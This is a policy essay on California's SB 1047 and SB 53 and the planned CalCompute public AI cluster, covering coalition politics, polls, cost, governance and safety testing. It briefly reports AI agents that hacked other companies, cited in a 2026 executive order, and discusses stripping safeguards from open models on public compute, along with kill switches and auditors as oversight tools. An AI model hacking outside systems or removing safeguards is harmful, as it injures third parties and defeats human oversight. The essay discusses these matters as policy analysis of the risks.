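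Alexander relied on anonymous sources who had supported SB 1047, and on this point he was plainly guessing. He did not say who made the deal or what each side gave up.

Calvin, who took part, said instead that Wiener became interested in AI risk by talking to people in San Francisco. Wiener published an "intent bill", a public outline of a law he meant to write, then contacted the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, ESCAA and Encode Justice for help turning it into detailed legislation. On *Scaling Laws*, Wiener likewise traced the bill to dinners and salons where people who worked in AI told him about its promise and their worries. He said he released the outline at the end of the 2023 session and that SB 1047 was largely consistent with it.

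Neither Calvin nor Wiener mentioned a bargain between the groups. In Calvin's version, the senator brought the partners together, and neither side needed to trade with the other. They may still have negotiated over the text. If the 2023 outline already included a public cluster, then CalCompute was not something ESCAA added in exchange for its support, but neither man said whether the outline included one.

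The cluster became more useful to the coalition after the veto. Wiener began SB 53 with CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, which he called the least controversial parts of SB 1047. The economic justice side may have added its proposal to a safety bill before, but this time the safety disclosures were added to a bill that already contained public computing.

### Ball and Alexander on allies from the left

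After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 suggested that safety groups join with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to pass a much broader AI law. In a passage that Alexander quoted at length, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called such a coalition an "unholy alliance" and warned that AI safety could become just another left-wing cause.

Ball argued that the movement's possible allies did not share its concern. Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047. He said some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe, and he thought they liked the bill because it would hurt AI. He saw the safety movement, by contrast, as pro-science and wary of heavy state intervention, and therefore as a long-term ally of people who want technological progress. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits,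 whistleblower protections or transparency rules, and looking for agreement on one of them.

Alexander replied that allies do not have to agree on everything, citing the wartime alliance against the Nazis. He had assumed the left would never work with people like him, but the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had treated the bill more fairly than he expected. He suspected the fight had shown the left that safety advocates were willing to oppose large tech companies. As for Ball's smaller pieces, Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 a good deal without softening the opposition. Alexander thought it was up to Ball to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill. Until then, he wanted to see which side offered the better deal.

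SB 53 partly settled this a year later. It closely resembled Ball's suggestion, with transparency rules and whistleblower protections but no audits. Anthropic backed it, and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet remained opposed, as Alexander would have predicted. But the safety groups did not have to give up their allies on the left for the narrower bill, since ESCAA still co-sponsored it and labor groups supported it.

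Ball's warning about hostility to technology also fits ESCAA poorly. He was worried about people who dislike AI in general, whereas Olle wants the state to buy computers so that more people can build AI. Ball might well object to that as state intervention.

### Polls

Both sides of the coalition said the public was with them. In their joint release on the veto, the co-sponsors put support for SB 1047 at 77 percent of California voters. Alexander reported 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against, from a poll whose wording supporters and opponents of the bill had agreed on. Wiener later recalled polling, some of it done jointly with opponents, that showed support "pushing 80%". The poll Alexander cited is the most trustworthy of these because neither side could choose the question alone, and it still showed a large majority in favor.

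Kevin Frazier, a law fellow who co-hosts *Scaling Laws*, doubted that such polls mean much. He compared them to asking people whether quasars will end the world when all they know about them is that the word sounds scary. His objection is fair for questions about a technical bill, but less so for questions about broad priorities. The Economic Security Project cited a Gallup survey from spring 2025 in which 80 percent of adults preferred safety and security to speed in AI development.

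The project used the Gallup figure to show support for "reining in AI", right after saying that AI should serve the public and not narrow corporate interests. But people can want slower and safer development without having a view on who should own the computers. Olle made a similar jump after the veto, when she said that most voters want leaders to prioritize AI safety and do not trust companies to do so by themselves. People could agree with that because they fear a bioweapon or because they resent Big Tech.

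These polls therefore cannot show whether Olle's argument or Calvin's won more support for the bills. To find out, a pollster could give a random half of the sample the argument about catastrophe and the other half the argument about corporate power, then ask everyone the same question about the bill. As the campaigners described them, none of these polls did that.

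## Whether public computing would spread power and make AI safer

### The case for a public option

Natalie Foster, the Economic Security Project's president, argued for CalCompute in a January 2025 CalMatters piece, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She compared computing power to a highway system and wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate it, shutting out startups that cannot afford their prices. Foster wanted a publicly run network to serve those startups, along with researchers and government agencies. Because the network would not need to make a profit, she expected it to face no pressure to put commercial interests first.

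Foster cited Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor who has written a good deal about public options. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) report the main arguments for public AI: governments can pay for useful work that companies neglect, add competition to a concentrated market and depend less on a few suppliers. Their paper is not independent support for Olle's view, because it grew out of a conference that the Economic Security Project co-hosted and they thank Olle and Chao for comments.

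The paper also shows how much "public AI" programs can differ. A government can buy services from AI companies, fund a network of universities, work through companies it partly owns, or build and run a service itself. Sitaraman and Parek call only the last a public option. Foster pointed to Empire AI, a $400 million cluster in New York, as a sign of momentum for her idea, but Sitaraman and Parek class it as a university network. New York State provides money, and scientists at the partner universities guide the technical decisions. Empire AI can help a professor at one of those universities a lot but may do nothing for an entrepreneur who cannot afford Amazon's prices.

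The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is even further from Foster's proposal. According to Sitaraman and Parek, it runs mainly on donations from AI companies and other private organizations. Researchers get computing time they would otherwise lack, but the donors decide how much to give.

### What SB 53 orders

SB 53 requires a plan for a computing cluster but does not build or fund one. The section on CalCompute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, sets up a consortium of 14 unpaid members within the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency's secretary appoints eight of them: four from universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three labor representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as consumer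 advocates and ethicists.

The agency must send the consortium's report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The report has to contain:

- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has;
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money;
- a proposal for how to govern and operate it;
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects;
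- an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it;
- details of any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other outside bodies;
- ways to give priority to the existing public workforce.

The law requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform and the staff to run it and help users, and the consortium must make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California. But the law leaves open who may use the cluster and who will choose among eligible users, so it does not guarantee a startup any access. It also lets the university accept private donations for CalCompute, and nothing in that section of the law bars AI companies from donating.

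The section's most important clause is its last, which keeps the section from taking effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. When Newsom signed the bill, the Economic Security Project announced that the law "creates CalCompute", and Olle said that "we have an investment in the computing power". Both statements were premature, since the state had neither a cluster nor the money to plan one.

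### CalCompute's position in December 2026

In spring 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, wrote on its website that the state could not form the consortium without an appropriation. The state left CalCompute out of its budget during the May review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). StateScoop reported separately that the budget did include $560,000 to help procurement staff with generative AI purchases and modernization.

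An independent group already working with the Government Operations Agency then organized a consortium on its own. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency had given its "blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to finish a report by January 1. But it is not the body the law describes. The Speaker and the Senate committee have not filled their six seats, so organized labor has no guaranteed say in the plan.

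The nonprofit behind this effort, also called CalCompute, asked donors for about $13,700. It wanted $3,700 for AI language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power for researchers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysts had assumed a more official process. In their analysis of SB 53, they wrote that the agency expected to use contract workers for the report, and warned of an unknown but possibly significant cost to the University of California if it had to run the cluster.

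Meanwhile, California's public institutions kept buying AI from companies. In June, Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. Echelman (2026) reported in *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* that the University of California announced another deal with OpenAI in November. But the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, which they say would cost a fraction of what commercial products do. The University of California is considering something similar. If the legislature pays for the colleges' plan, California may get some public computing for AI without CalCompute.

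In autumn 2026, Newsom focused on dangerous models. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, he cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and AI agents that had hacked other companies. He asked the Government Operations Agency to consider placing independent auditors inside AI labs and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order did not revive CalCompute, which was also in that bill, and does not mention public computing.

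The agency brought it back anyway in its report of November 16. As StateScoop summarized it, the report recommends that the state establish CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource, so that independent researchers can test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations would fund CalCompute. That money won't arrive soon, because the agency has until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for certifying these organizations.

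*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's press release on the report, also omits CalCompute from its headline proposals. Those proposals are mandatory safety standards, independent oversight, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to pay for a cluster.

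The report changes the argument for CalCompute. The agency wants the cluster mainly for checking AI companies. Romo, whose priorities are close to Olle's, supports that but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of communities' larger need for some control over the technology.

### What a state can afford

A public cluster would be tiny compared with the companies' own clusters. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in January 2025 that the company was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year. At that rate, roughly $220 million a day, Microsoft's spending would match Empire AI's entire $400 million in less than two days.

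The federal government has not done much better. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculated that the national research pilot offers about as much computing power as 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is probably too little for the country's researchers. The European Union's program, EuroHPC, is larger, with a budget of about 7 billion euros from 2021 through 2027. Nagar and Eaves doubt that EuroHPC and a newer program of AI hubs will together close Europe's computing gap.

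At this scale, CalCompute would do little to weaken the big cloud companies. A public option puts pressure on private prices only if many customers can switch to it, and a cluster of a few thousand chips would soon be full.

A public cluster could still matter a great deal to the people who get access to it. Russell Wald, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* that even the best-equipped universities typically have only a few hundred advanced chips. A shared cluster of several thousand would let some of their researchers attempt projects they can't do now. This is a good reason to build one, but it has more to do with science funding than with corporate power.

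Staff may be harder to get than machines. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood responded to an earlier paper in which Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that the federal government should own and run its own AI infrastructure. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, thought it absurd to expect "more affordable mission-driven staff" when AI companies pay so well. But he praised the supercomputers that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation provide with contractors' help. His objection is therefore weaker against a cluster at the University of California, which already has a supercomputer center in San Diego, than against an attempt to copy the whole industry.

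California could also connect the computers it already has. CENIC's *Reimagining Supercomputing with the Distributed Bring-Your-Own-Resources Model* presents a distributed system as an alternative to large supercomputing centers. CENIC runs the network that links the state's schools, colleges and universities. Such a system might be cheaper to start, but it would not by itself provide many more advanced chips.

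### Whether the market is really closed

Lockwood's other main objection was that the AI industry has plenty of competition. He saw a "land grab" among startups and large companies, and asked why people in the industry were working more than 60 hours a week if they had so few rivals. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, also thinks the industry is competitive.

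The Economic Security Project replies with Chao's argument that the bottleneck is lower down, in cloud services and chips. This partly answers Lockwood, since long hours at AI labs are weak evidence of how much cloud companies compete. But Foster gives no market shares or evidence of excessive prices, and three large sellers can compete hard.

Nagar and Eaves instead attribute the high price of chips to high demand and the difficulty of making them. If these are the main causes, stricter antitrust enforcement would not make computing cheap. A public cluster would reserve some chips for people who cannot outbid a company, though it would not add to the world's supply.

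Their case for doing so would hold even without a monopoly, because scientific knowledge is what economists call a public good. Nobody can be kept from benefiting from it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A university that makes a discovery therefore collects little of its value and cannot afford to bid for chips against a company selling a product. I think this is a sounder basis for CalCompute than the claim that three firms control the market, though it justifies access for researchers better than access for ordinary startups, which can raise money from investors.

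Foster's three cloud companies are also a different group from the developers that SB 53 regulates, though Google belongs to both. If CalCompute took some customers from Amazon, the public would still have no more say over what OpenAI releases.

### Who would supply the cluster

A public cluster would probably use chips from the dominant companies. Nagar and Eaves describe a supply chain in which firms like Nvidia design leading chips and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. The Chinese state has put far more effort into computing than California is considering, yet American export controls can still leave China short of advanced chips.

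Owning the machines would, however, end the dependence on companies that rent out computing, which can raise their prices or change their terms while a project is under way. A chip maker has much less influence over hardware it has already sold, at least until the buyer needs newer chips. This makes SB 53's "fully owned and hosted" requirement important, because a cheaper plan to buy cloud credits from Amazon would leave Amazon in charge of the machines.

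Public ownership would not settle who controls the cluster. Lockwood doubted that anything run by government would be free from the influence of powerful private citizens, given how American politicians finance their campaigns. His point has some weight in California because the law permits private donations. The nonprofit preparing the unofficial report lists related questions, including how to form partnerships without becoming locked in to a company and how to keep a small group from gaining control of the cluster.

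### Independent testing

A September 2025 analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described CalCompute as a resource for "AI research and safety testing". Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, gave Marketplace the main argument for this use. She said companies may avoid publishing findings that could lead to regulation or lawsuits, and outsiders cannot fully inspect commercial frontier models. EleutherAI had to build its own models from scratch to study how to prevent a model from giving bioweapon instructions. Public computing would help more groups build models for this kind of research.

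A public cluster would help less with testing the companies' own models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models, to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. That is an awkward way to fund an independent inquiry. Public money would be better, but the state could provide it through a grant. Owning chips would not let an investigator run a closed model unless its developer handed over a copy. Testers need a legal right of access to such models, which the state could create with or without a cluster.

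CalCompute would be most useful for safety research on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Researchers could study why safeguards fail or check published results. They may also learn something about closed models, although a smaller open model may lack the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous.

### The danger of wider access

The same computing power could help someone make a model more dangerous, and the size of the cluster determines by how much. Nagar and Eaves put the federal pilot at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. Training a model at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would take such a system about 307 days running at full capacity and doing nothing else, or about two years at a more realistic 40 percent efficiency. A user with a small share of the machine could not secretly train a frontier model on it.

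Modifying an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. Someone could download an open model and use CalCompute to strip out its safeguards, as in Calvin's example about Meta. The nonprofit planning the cluster recognizes this danger and wants to study how people might misuse open models on its platform. But a person with bad intentions can already rent chips from a private company. If CalCompute reviewed projects and kept records of what users ran, it would be a poor place to do this and would add little risk. EuroHPC, for example, requires researchers to apply, and companies that use it must promise to publish their results. That promise is reasonable for most research, but not for a project that finds a new way to make a weapon.

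A small cluster is also unlikely to speed up the race among AI companies, since it could not produce a serious rival to their models. A very large one might add to the competitive pressure that Calvin blamed for corporate carelessness, unless its operators agreed to stay out of frontier development. This complicates Olle's hope that public computing can both spread power and protect people, because a larger CalCompute could do more to reduce the companies' control over AI, but California would have to restrict its use more carefully.
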